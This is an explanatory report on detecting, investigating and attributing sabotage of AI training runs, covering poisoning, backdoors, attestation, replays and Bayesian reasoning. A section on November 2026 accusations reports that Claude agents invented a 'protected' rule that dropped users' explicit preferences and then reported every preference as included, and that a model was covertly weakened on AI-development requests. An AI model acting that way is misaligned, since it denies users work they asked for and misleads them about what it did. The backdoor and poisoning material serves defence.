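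A valid signature on a model shows only that someone with the key approved those exact bytes. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a signature doesn't guarantee performance or robustness, which depend on the training process and the data. A poisoned model can have a valid signature, and so can one trained badly because of faulty code.

### Recording where everything came from

A provenance record provides some of the information that a signature doesn't. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record each document's web address and date, every filter and change they applied to it, and which model wrote any AI-generated text. If a source later proves to be poisoned, the developer can find out which models were trained on it and when.

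A full version of this record would include the weights, gradients and other details at every training step, which Banerjee and Aarne warn would probably overwhelm storage. For the largest K2-Horizon model, storing 758 gigabytes of weights at each of 450,000 steps would take about 341 petabytes. A list of the documents used at each step is far smaller. At a thousand tokens per document, each step uses about 34,000 documents. With eight bytes to identify each one, the list for the whole run comes to about 122 gigabytes, less than a sixth of one checkpoint. Together with the code version, settings and random seeds, the list would let the developer repeat part of the run later.

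Thiergart and colleagues also propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing what the software flags. They concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so they want developers to record which detector version screened each item and rescreen old data when detectors improve.

Staging keeps out crudely poisoned data but delays the use of new data. The records fail where people bypass them, for instance by copying a file by hand, or where a contractor supplies data without saying how it was made. Signing a record identifies who made the claim but doesn't make it true, and the Coalition for Secure AI's remedy for a false claim is to stop trusting that signer.

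### Checking hardware and firmware

A developer can check firmware in a similar way. When a server or chip starts, a protected component hashes each piece of software before it runs. The chip signs these hashes with a key that its manufacturer built in, and another computer compares them with a list of approved values. This process, called attestation, would expose altered firmware that survives reinstalling the operating system. The signed results would also show investigators which machines started with the wrong code and when.

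Measurements taken at start-up don't reveal later changes to memory, or flaws in firmware that the manufacturer has properly signed. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want AI chips to block even the server's main processor from accessing their memory. They say that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on that processor, and that manufacturers don't claim their commercial designs can withstand physical attack. Developers would have to agree on the missing features with chip makers years in advance, before the designs are final.

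They also propose testing a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to check that the chips reject unsigned code and block the server from accessing their memory. Testing a sample can show whether the design works, but it will probably miss the tampering if only a few chips have been altered. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 are altered, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

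Operators can take cheaper steps now. WilmerHale advises them to turn off vendors' remote access by default, accept only authenticated updates, and keep the networks for power, cooling and building controls apart. The firm recounts that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and warmed the food until shops had to discard it. US agencies warn that state-backed hackers are already inside critical infrastructure and waiting, so WilmerHale also tells operators to search their own systems for such intruders.

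Most of the work this creates is keeping the list of approved values up to date. Every legitimate firmware update changes those values, and if nobody updates the list, staff will see false alarms and get used to ignoring them.

### Keeping copies at separate sites

Copies stored elsewhere protect a developer if a site is destroyed or an intruder deletes files. An untouched copy is also good evidence, because investigators can compare it with the damaged one. Storage is affordable, since thirty checkpoints of 758 gigabytes each take up about 23 terabytes. Checkpoints that also hold the optimiser's working values, which are needed to resume a run exactly, are several times larger.

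The copies have to be independent. If software synchronises two sites automatically, it will soon overwrite the good copy with the corrupted one. If one administrator's account can delete both copies, so can an attacker who takes over that account. WilmerHale warns that apparently redundant sites may share a vendor, firmware, an electrical substation or a fibre route, and recommends testing whether a site can run safely without outside connections. The most likely failure is probably that nobody has tried to restore a model from the backup, so staff may discover only during a recovery that the decryption key was lost with the original site.

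Each backup copy of a model's weights also gives thieves another place to steal them from. Thiergart and colleagues recommend confining each store of weights to one building and limiting how fast data can leave it, so larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. This will make the weights safer but backups slower and less frequent.

### What it costs to go back

Suppose training costs $2 million a day, tampering begins on day 25, and the developer discovers it on day 40. The last verified checkpoint is from day 21. A checkpoint is verified if its files match their signatures and approved code and settings produced it. Restoring this one discards 19 days of work, or $38 million. Four of those days, worth $8 million, came before the tampering but are lost because the developer has no verified checkpoint from them.

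Verifying checkpoints more often limits the loss. If the developer verifies a checkpoint every k days and each check catches any tampering, it never has to discard more than k days of training, or $2 million × k. The first row of the table assumes that the next check was due on day 42 and that the developer found the problem earlier by other means.

| Days between checks | Tampering found | Restored from | Loss |
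|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Day 40 | Day 21 | $38 million |
| 7 | Day 28 | Day 21 | $14 million |
| 3 | Day 27 | Day 24 | $6 million |

Real checks sometimes miss tampering. If each weekly check has a 50% chance of catching it, the developer will need two checks on average and lose about $28 million. The developer may also have marked a corrupted checkpoint as verified by then, so it has to work out when the tampering began before choosing where to restart.

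Checks cost money too. Let each check cost v, the run last N days, training cost c a day, and p be the probability of tampering during the run. The expected cost of checking and of lost work is

vN/k + pck,

which is lowest when k = √(vN/(pc)). For a 90-day run with a 2% chance of tampering and checks at $200,000 each, the best interval is about 21 days. If a check costs $20,000, it falls to about 7 days. Accidental faults are much more common than sabotage, and the same checks catch many of them, so a developer has good reason to check more often than this formula suggests.

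Restoring a checkpoint is useless if the cause of the damage remains. Suppose the intruder added poisoned documents to the data that the model trained on from day 25 onwards. If the developer goes back to day 21 but keeps the same dataset, the model will train on those documents again. When training reaches day 40 again, the developer will have spent another $38 million on a model with the same fault. A malicious software package, altered firmware or a stolen account that still works would have a similar effect.

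The poisoned data may also have entered training before the checkpoint was saved. If the provenance record shows that training on documents from the bad source began on day 10, the day-21 checkpoint is already affected by them, even though its signature is valid. The developer must then either return to a checkpoint from before day 10, losing more than $60 million of work, or accept the risk that some of the poison's effect remains.

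The developer should therefore copy the affected machines and logs as evidence, shut the intruder out and remove the bad data or code before it restarts training. Meanwhile, it usually has to pay for the idle machines, so a five-day investigation could add up to $10 million. Some attacks require no restoration. For example, if the intruder only slowed the cluster down, the weights are sound and training can continue from the latest checkpoint.

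### RAND's security levels

Many of these measures also appear in RAND's (2024) scheme for protecting model weights. RAND, an American research institute, drew on interviews with 32 experts for the scheme, which defines five security levels according to which attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
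|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, access logs, backup tools |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, comparison of systems with a clean reference |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Logs protected in hardware, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
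| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

RAND considers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and explicitly excludes integrity and availability. Several of its measures still work against sabotage, particularly requiring approval from several people and comparing against a clean reference. Others, such as limiting outgoing data, do little. That limit can make stealing 758 gigabytes very slow, but a saboteur mostly needs to get something into the system, and 250 poisoned documents amount to about two megabytes.

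At SL5, protection against theft can make sabotage more damaging. RAND rules out any way of recovering a lost encryption key, because a thief could use the same method. A saboteur who destroyed the key would therefore make every encrypted copy of the weights useless. RAND also puts security well ahead of availability. For example, it would forbid engineers to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. A developer worried about both threats could split a recovery key among several people in different places. This would weaken protection against theft somewhat, but deleting one key would no longer destroy the model.

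RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research methods and know-how, listing 44 ways of attacking them and defining another five levels. It too focuses on unauthorised disclosure.

### What organisations had adopted by late 2026

Model signing has made the most visible progress. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool that can sign models of any size and format. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Signing published models protects people who download them, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia or anyone else signs checkpoints during training. Sigstore's announcement of the same tool described signed datasets and trusted provenance as future steps.

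Many high-security organisations already use NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls. It covers two-person approval, signed code and firmware checks, but each organisation decides where to apply them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST write voluntary frameworks with concrete guidance for every stage of AI development.

Thiergart and colleagues have made a start by adapting the NIST catalogue to AI. Unlike RAND in 2024, they set out to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Their March 2026 text is a preliminary draft that covers only measures needing years of preparation, such as special buildings and chips. They thank security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but state that this doesn't imply endorsement. RAND considered SL5 unattainable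 in 2024, and the task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

Much of the rest is still a proposal. *AI Security Priorities*, the work of more than 20 specialists and leaders, ranks the tasks ahead by importance and cost-effectiveness. Hardware that protects running models is fourth in importance, methods for auditing AI companies are seventh, and tamper-proof modules for model weights are eighth. Response plans for AI security incidents are third in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could expand the company's market.

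Money alone may not be enough to reach the highest level of security. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out agents of a determined state, and suggest that governments may have to help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

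## Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

Large training runs fail by accident so often that a failure alone is very weak evidence of an attack. To make a case for sabotage, an investigator needs evidence that accidents rarely produce, and so must know what accidental failures normally look like.

### How often training fails by accident

Meta published the best-known figures on ordinary failures in AI training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days of pre-training its largest Llama 3 model, on as many as 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, the company counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, and the other 419 averaged about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software restarted the run nearly every time, and only three interruptions required significant manual work. The cluster's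 speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat.

Chips and recovery software have changed since those figures were recorded, but larger clusters have more parts that can fail. If chips still failed as often as Meta's did, a run on 100,000 of them would stop about every half hour. The K2 Team's 2026 record of 40 rollbacks to before the latest checkpoint shows that a run can also go wrong repeatedly without any machine breaking down.

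Silent data corruption, an error that the hardware doesn't report, is the accident that most resembles sabotage. Meta listed it as the cause of only six of the 419 interruptions, but that count excludes errors that didn't stop the run or that nobody recognised. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026) found that such errors may behave like harmless numerical noise, but can also make the loss jump, stall the model's progress or permanently change its weights. They propose checking each update to the weights and recomputing the latest step if the update looks harmful. This worked well on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, which are all very small by current standards.

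Where the error occurs also matters. In each training step, the software first runs text through the model to get its predictions (the forward pass), then works backwards to calculate the gradients (the backward pass). In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into both. In the forward pass, lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers used to calculate which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. In the backward pass, the damage depended mostly on the size of the gradients, and the location of the error made little difference. Their protection against both kinds of error added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time of two small models. If the percentage increase were the same on a $180 million run, it would cost the developer about $3 million to $12 million.

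A brief hardware fault can therefore leave a permanent mark on a model and be gone by the time anyone tests the chip.

### Stuxnet and fast16

Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, did damage that looked like poor engineering. Analysts at the security company Symantec found that it raised the frequency of the motors that spin the centrifuges from about 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for fifteen minutes, waited nearly four weeks, and then slowed them almost to a standstill for fifty minutes. Iran's centrifuges were an old design that often broke down, so its engineers had many innocent explanations when one failed.

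The Iranian engineers also couldn't trust their instruments. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the industrial security consultant Ralph Langner writes that an earlier version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the operators in a loop while it raised the gas pressure. Langner thinks the attackers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but chose to shorten their working lives, so that the Iranians would doubt their own competence.

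An AI developer has the same two weaknesses. Its equipment fails regularly, and it learns about failures from monitoring software on the same network as the equipment. It can reduce the second weakness by taking some measurements separately, for example by checking the servers' reported power use against the building's electricity meter.

The fast16 malware is a closer precedent, because it tampered with calculations. Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the American security firm SentinelOne presented their analysis in April 2026 and dated the malware to 2005, about five years before Stuxnet became public. Its driver loads when the computer starts and alters program code as the machine reads it from disk, according to their description, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage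 Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that the targets were programs for high-precision calculation. A victim might get faulty research results, or use them to build equipment that later broke.

Anyone with a copy of fast16 can check how it works, but the code alone can't show whether it ever corrupted a real calculation. The sponsor is also uncertain. SecurityWeek reports evidence that the United States may have developed it. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, says that it is almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that the attackers used it against Iran. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a critical analysis by the Chinese security firm Antiy, treats even the 2005 date as an allegation.

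Because fast16 changed the code as it loaded from disk into memory, the file on disk could stay intact and still match its recorded hash. It also spread between computers, so a scientist who repeated a calculation on another machine might have got the same wrong answer. A developer that repeats a suspicious piece of training should therefore use machines that it has set up separately from a trusted source.

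### Investigating a suspicious failure

Investigators should preserve the evidence before anyone repairs anything. Restarting a server erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of altered weights or malicious code, and routine clean-up deletes old checkpoints. A developer whose run stops every three hours can't preserve everything each time, but it can decide in advance which failures deserve more care, such as those with missing log entries or a change that nobody approved. In those cases, engineers can swap in a spare server and keep the suspect one switched on but disconnected from the network. They should also pause checkpoint deletion and copy the logs to storage that the cluster's administrators can't alter.

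The investigators can then work through the checks below, roughly in order of cost.

| Check | What a normal result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Compare loss, speed and benchmark scores with forecasts | A general decline larger than the usual forecasting error | Backdoors, narrow faults, small losses |
| Compare hashes of weights, code and data with signed records | Changes to the stored files since signing | Faults already present at signing, changes made in memory |
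| Replay a stretch of training from a trusted checkpoint | Passing hardware faults and unrecorded interference in that stretch | Faults in the data, code or settings, which the replay repeats |
| Repeat the same steps on other hardware | A fault confined to the original machines | Faults in data or code, or tampering that affects both sets of machines |
| Trace every change to the data | Unrecorded additions and deletions | Data that was harmful when it arrived, approvals from a stolen account |
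| Test for conditional behaviour | The triggers and behaviours tested | All the others |

An abnormal result can help engineers locate a fault but seldom shows whether someone caused it deliberately. If the loss matches the forecast but the programming score is low, the fault may be in the programming data or in the test itself. Engineers can check by running an old, trusted checkpoint through the same test. If its score has fallen too, the test has changed and the model may be fine. A hash mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a failing disk or an engineer who forgot to sign an update.

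Since hashes don't reveal poisoned data, investigators also need the provenance record, which shows which documents the model was trained on shortly before its results worsened. They can remove the documents from one source and repeat that stretch of training to see whether the problem disappears. If it does, those documents caused the problem, but investigators still don't know whether anyone planted them.

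### Why a replay may not match

In principle, the same weights, data, code and settings should always produce the same result. In practice, two honest runs usually differ slightly, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A training cluster adds up gradients from thousands of chips, and the order can depend on which chips finish first. The tiny differences feed into the next step and grow. After a few hundred steps, the weights from a replayed run will have a different hash from the originals even if nobody interfered. A developer can make its software add in a fixed order, but this usually slows training, and the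 original run has to use that order from the start.

Otherwise, investigators can replay the same stretch several times and measure how much the results vary. In the earlier example of a disappointing model, the original run ended at a loss of 1.800. Suppose that five clean replays of its second half end at 1.779, 1.780, 1.781, 1.782 and 1.783. The original is far outside this range, so something was different the first time. A loss of 1.784 would not have supported that conclusion, because with only five replays and this much variation, the original would have to differ from their average by about 0.005 to be good evidence of a difference. A saboteur who did less damage than that would escape this check, though the harm from one such attack would also be small.

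Replays cost less when the developer has kept more checkpoints. Suppose a run has 450,000 steps, like the K2 Team's, and takes 90 days at $2 million a day, and that interference continued once it began. Investigators can replay a stretch near the middle of the run, then search the earlier half in the same way if the replay differs from the original, or the later half if it matches. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, there are 1,800 stretches costing $100,000 each, and investigators can find where the interference began in 11 replays, for $1.1 million. With a checkpoint only every 5,000 steps, each stretch costs $2 million and the search takes seven replays, for $14 million. Both totals rise if random variation means each stretch must be replayed several times.

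Changing the hardware helps investigators interpret a mismatch. If the error stays with one server when engineers move it, the fault is in that server, and a firmware check can help show whether someone tampered with it. If the error appears on every machine at the same training step, the cause is more likely to be the data or the software. An error that never returns suggests a temporary hardware fault, but an intruder who altered the weights once and left would produce the same pattern.

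### Testing for hidden behaviour

Finding a backdoor is harder, since investigators don't know what triggers it. They can vary the language, date, customer name and programming environment in their test questions and compare the answers with those of an earlier model, but they can't try every possible trigger. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, so a million guesses would cover about 0.0005% of them.

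Attackers can also choose a trigger that laboratory tests are unlikely to contain. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers together, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. In their fictional 2028 scenario, the poisoned coding model adds security flaws so rarely that its error rate stays within the normal range, and its developer takes nine months to discover the poisoning.

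Passing a series of tests puts a probable upper limit on how often a model fails under the conditions tested. If a model fails a fraction f of the time, the probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. A model that passes 300 tests therefore probably fails less than 1% of the time on questions of that kind. This limit does not apply to questions containing a trigger that none of the tests included.

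### Estimating the probability of sabotage

Each check produces evidence that is more common in sabotage than in accidents, or less common, and Bayes' rule combines these comparisons into a probability:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign in sabotage / chance of the sign in an ordinary failure).

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of serious failures at a developer are sabotage, and that an unrecorded change to the training settings turns up in 60% of sabotage cases and 3% of ordinary failures. Among 10,000 serious failures, 100 would be sabotage, and 60 of those would show such a change, as would 297 of the 9,900 ordinary failures. If investigators find an unrecorded change, the probability of sabotage therefore rises from 1% to 60/357, or about 17%. The change is 20 times as common in sabotage as in ordinary failures, but ordinary failure is still the more likely explanation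 because it is 99 times as common as sabotage.

The investigators then find that log entries from the same hours are missing, which happens in 50% of sabotage cases and 0.5% of ordinary failures. If the two signs are independent, 30 of the 60 sabotage cases would also have missing entries, but so would about 1.5 of the 297 ordinary ones. The probability of sabotage rises to 30/31.5, or about 95%.

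The two signs are independent if, within each group of failures, cases with an unrecorded change are no more likely than the rest to have missing log entries. This is often false. A storage fault could erase both the record of an approved change and the log entries around it. Suppose that, for this reason, 10% of the ordinary failures with an unrecorded change also have missing entries. About 30 ordinary cases would then show both signs, against 30 of sabotage, so the probability of sabotage would be only 50%. If the two signs always occurred together, it would stay at 17%. Before multiplying, investigators should ask whether one innocent event could have produced both signs.

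The probability of sabotage also depends on the share of failures assumed to be sabotage at the start, and nobody has good data for that figure. If it is only 0.1%, the same two independent signs raise the probability to about 67%. If it is 5%, the unrecorded change alone raises it to about 51%. An employee with a serious grievance, like the intern in ByteDance's account, or a government warning about an intruder could justify a higher starting figure. Investigators must then not count the same warning again as a later sign.

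Investigators can also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage by checking too many details. Suppose an investigator examines 50 unrelated details, each of which looks odd in 3% of ordinary failures. The chance that at least one looks odd is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, even if nobody attacked. Investigators can avoid much of this problem by deciding beforehand which signs would count as evidence. The developer needn't be nearly certain before it acts. A 17% probability of sabotage is enough to justify copying the logs and replacing passwords, which takes little effort, but not accusing anyone, which requires separately weighing the evidence against named suspects.

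### When the supplier is also a competitor

Many AI developers write their training code with the help of another AI company's model. That company may have a motive to slow its customers down, and it wouldn't need to break into their systems. In November 2026, users accused Anthropic's Claude models of sabotaging their work. Anthropic denied it, but five months earlier it had deliberately given some users weaker answers without telling them.

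When Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June, its original documentation described measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about building frontier language models, including work on pre-training systems, large training clusters and AI chip design (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, whereas Fable openly redirected requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

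Fortune reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert also condemned it. Anthropic reversed it within two days. According to Futurism, the company apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says that Claude's own apps now pass such requests to an Opus model and tell the user, and that the standard programming interface blocks them and returns a reason. The company's stated motive was concern about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker.

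The hidden limits changed only the answers of Anthropic's own model, as does the covert defence against distillation that US agencies recommend. But the limits affected customers asking for help, who might have built worse training systems if they followed the weakened advice. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, so customers who read it could learn that the limits existed, but not which answers they had affected.

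### The accusations of November 2026

A developer known as Astropulse, who makes image models for pixel art, posted one of the most widely shared complaints about Claude. He wrote that a model Claude had helped him build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean images after 4,000. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that he also claimed Claude had ignored his instructions, built something other than what it described and slowed his training runs.

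Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, said that Claude had added rules that ignored members' stated preferences about skin tone and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. By his account, an engineer told Claude in October to test every preference about looks, and Keeper's machine-learning lead then said to keep all of them unless they reduced accuracy. Claude's helper agents nevertheless classed ethnicity and skin tone as "protected" and left them out. In a message it drafted later, Claude said that every preference was included. According to Keeper, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

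Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work, according to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, a Romanian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. He said that Claude can be too cautious on long tasks and stick to rules it has made up, and that Anthropic sees this in its own projects too. He acknowledged the limits on answers during Fable 5's first two days and called them a mistake that the company had quickly corrected.

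Anthropic also acknowledges that it used training to limit some abilities of the newer Fable 5.2 that could speed up AI development. According to Playtech, Anthropic's documentation says that ordinary programming is unaffected. The company maintains that limiting a model's abilities is different from secretly damaging a customer's project. That distinction is reasonable if customers know about the limit. But the limit is harder to notice than a blocked request, because the model is simply worse at the task and there is no redirection to report.

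The size of the reduction is unclear. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the outside organisation METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The blog suggests that Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy, but this is a guess about motive, and Anthropic's acknowledgement doesn't confirm it.

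### What the evidence supports

Keeper's logs are the strongest part of the accusers' case. If they are genuine and complete, Claude discarded data that Keeper had explicitly asked it to keep and misreported what it had done. The logs don't establish that Anthropic intended this. Keeper is a matchmaking service and doesn't compete with Anthropic, and the published code change credits Claude Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.2. The agents wrote their reason into the work records, and the rule they applied also discarded preferences about features that Keeper's model didn't track, such as freckles. A rule that the agents invented and applied badly explains these details better than a plan to harm Keeper.

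The charge about the IQ model rests on weaker evidence. Kozloski said he had told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. That instruction makes a model more likely to describe ordinary bugs as sabotage, and Neon belongs to one of Anthropic's competitors. A fair audit would have mixed Claude's code with code from people and other models, hidden who wrote each piece, and asked for faults of every kind. Astropulse compared only one project built with each assistant, and two such projects can differ for many reasons besides sabotage.

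Some users also asked Claude about the failures, and it apologised. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, told reporters that the apologies prove nothing, because a chatbot may accept blame and apologise even when its original decision was justified.

A drop in quality that looks deliberate can also have an innocent cause. In August 2025 many users complained that Claude had become worse at programming, and some suspected Anthropic of holding it back on purpose, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* then reported that Anthropic attributed the drop to three separate technical faults, including one that sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's internal checks had missed the faults at first.

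### A blinded comparison

A customer can test for unequal treatment without access to the supplier's systems. It could write a large set of programming tasks, each in two versions that need the same code, one described as work on a language model and the other as, for example, sales forecasting. It would then pick one version of each task at random, send the tasks in mixed order over several days, and have the results graded by people who don't know which description the model was given. If the two kinds of task were sent separately, a temporary fault like those of 2025 could affect one kind more than the other.

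Suppose that the true failure rates are 10% for the sales version and 16% for the language-model version. With n tasks in each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84)/n].

| Tasks per group | Expected failures | Standard error (percentage points) | Typical 95% range for the difference (points) | Chance of detecting it |
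|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 and 32 | 3.3 | −0.6 to 12.6 | 43% |
| 600 | 60 and 96 | 1.9 | 2.2 to 9.8 | 87% |

The last column uses the conventional test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. With 200 tasks per group, the customer would miss a real gap of this size more than half the time, but with 600 the customer would usually find it. Two projects, or a few dozen screenshots chosen because they looked suspicious, can't show whether such a gap exists.

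The customer should also choose tasks from the areas that the supplier has said it restricts, because a sample of ordinary traffic may miss a hidden limit. If the limit affects 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, 600 ordinary requests have only about a 16% chance of including an affected one. Changing a task's description may not expose a limit built in through training, because the model could be worse at the underlying skill whatever the task is called. To check for this, the customer can give restricted and unrestricted kinds of task to the suspected model, an earlier version and a competitor's model, and see whether the suspected model does unusually badly only on the restricted kind.

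A confirmed gap in failure rates would give the customer good reason to change suppliers for that work. It wouldn't prove sabotage, since a disclosed limit, a secret limit or a training mistake could each produce the same gap. The supplier holds most of the records that could distinguish these causes.

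## Working out who is responsible

Once investigators believe that someone damaged a model on purpose, they have to find out who did it and whether that person was acting for somebody else. They usually work from traces in the developer's systems to the machines the attacker used, then to the people who operated those machines, the organisation those people belong to, and finally a sponsor that ordered the attack or knowingly tolerated it.

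The doubts at each link add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators are 95% sure they have found the right server and 90% sure who was operating it. They are also 90% sure that this person belonged to a particular hacking group, and 70% sure that a government directed the group. If each figure assumes that the earlier links hold, the probability that the whole chain is right is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.54,

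which is little better than a coin toss. Sometimes one piece of evidence bypasses the middle of the chain. An intercepted order from a minister would identify the sponsor even if nobody ever learned the operators' names.

### From a machine to a sponsor

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that attribution is a matter of degree, and that the result depends on how much time, skill and political effort a government puts in. Many writers at the time treated it as a technical problem that could either be solved or not. Rid and Buchanan divide the work into three levels. Technical staff establish how the attacker got in and what the malicious code did. Operational analysts combine this with other information and develop competing explanations. Leaders and senior analysts then judge who was responsible and why, and look for weaknesses in the analysts' reasoning. Uncertainty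 tends to grow from one level to the next, because a log file can show how an intruder entered but rarely what the intruder wanted.

Governments with capable intelligence services have an advantage at the higher levels because they can use more kinds of sources. In 1998 American officials discovered Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Defense Department, NASA and other bodies. The traces on the victims' computers were not enough to identify the culprit. A military task force also used intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images, which could show whether communications equipment at suspect buildings had been installed recently. The investigators eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

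A private company can sometimes gather strong evidence of who is responsible, too. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike noticed the nickname "cpyy" in a series of breaches and used registration data to connect it to a man's real name. The man's online photographs, including a folder labelled "office", showed military hats and a building in Shanghai. The researcher matched the building to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, though they report that staff at two other security firms were more sceptical of research into online identities.

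An AI developer can do most of the technical work itself, since it owns the logs, but it can seldom identify a sponsor without help. Part of the attack may also have taken place at another company. In 2011 intruders broke into the security firm RSA, and someone reportedly used what they took to break into the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. If a developer installs a malicious software package, the best traces of the attacker may be on the computers of the people who maintain the package.

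### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can show | How an attacker can fake or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers and domain names | Links to earlier attacks, sometimes a customer's name or location | Hijack a stranger's server or one that another group has used |
| Tools | Common authors or a common supplier, if the code is rare | Copy code that others have published |
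| Working habits | Time zone, language, experience | Change the clock and language settings, work at odd hours |
| Targets | What the attacker wanted and who would gain | Attack extra targets as decoys |
| Money | Who paid for the servers or hired the attacker | Use intermediaries, stolen cards or accounts in someone else's name |
| Human and signals intelligence | Who gave the order | Plant a lying informant or stage a conversation |

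The tools used in an attack are strong evidence of who carried it out only if few people have them. Researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet's makers also wrote Duqu, a later spying program, because the two programs shared important modules whose code was not widely available. Stuxnet's makers also needed detailed knowledge of the Natanz plant and probably a set of the same centrifuges for testing, which few governments could have obtained. An attack on an AI developer may need similarly rare knowledge. If poisoned documents repeatedly pass a filter that the developer has never published, the attacker may well have seen the filter or recruited someone who had.

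Rid and Buchanan advise investigators to take the possibility of an insider more seriously when an attack required knowledge that outsiders could not easily get. They also note that insiders were the most common culprits in the few known cases of successful, deliberate sabotage of industrial control systems.

Working habits are easier to fake, since anyone can put a program on a schedule. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, prosecutors noted that the officers had set their malicious software to check for instructions only during weekday business hours in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia are in the same time zone, so the hours alone could not identify the country. Investigators mostly use such patterns to support a conclusion they have reached by other means.

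Attackers who are careful for months can still reveal their identity through a single mistake. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a post containing an email address with his real name.

Tracing payments can identify an attack's sponsor when the attack itself doesn't. In the Liberian telecoms case, the flood of traffic that disabled Lonestar could not have shown that an official at its competitor had hired the hacker. But an AI developer has no power to examine other people's bank accounts. Human and signals intelligence can be the most direct evidence of who gave an order, but intelligence services often keep it secret, so outsiders can't check whether an informant lied.

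Investigators may correctly identify an attacker and still not know what the attacker intended. Rid and Buchanan point out that intruders in an unfamiliar network can cause damage by accident. Someone secretly copying checkpoints, for example, could overload the storage system and crash a training run. *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* adds that hacking operations often proceed in stages and serve several purposes, which makes it hard to judge how much blame even a known attacker deserves.

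### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Olympic website reportedly went offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets, and the wireless network failed for reporters at the site. Researchers soon found clues in the code that suggested several different culprits.

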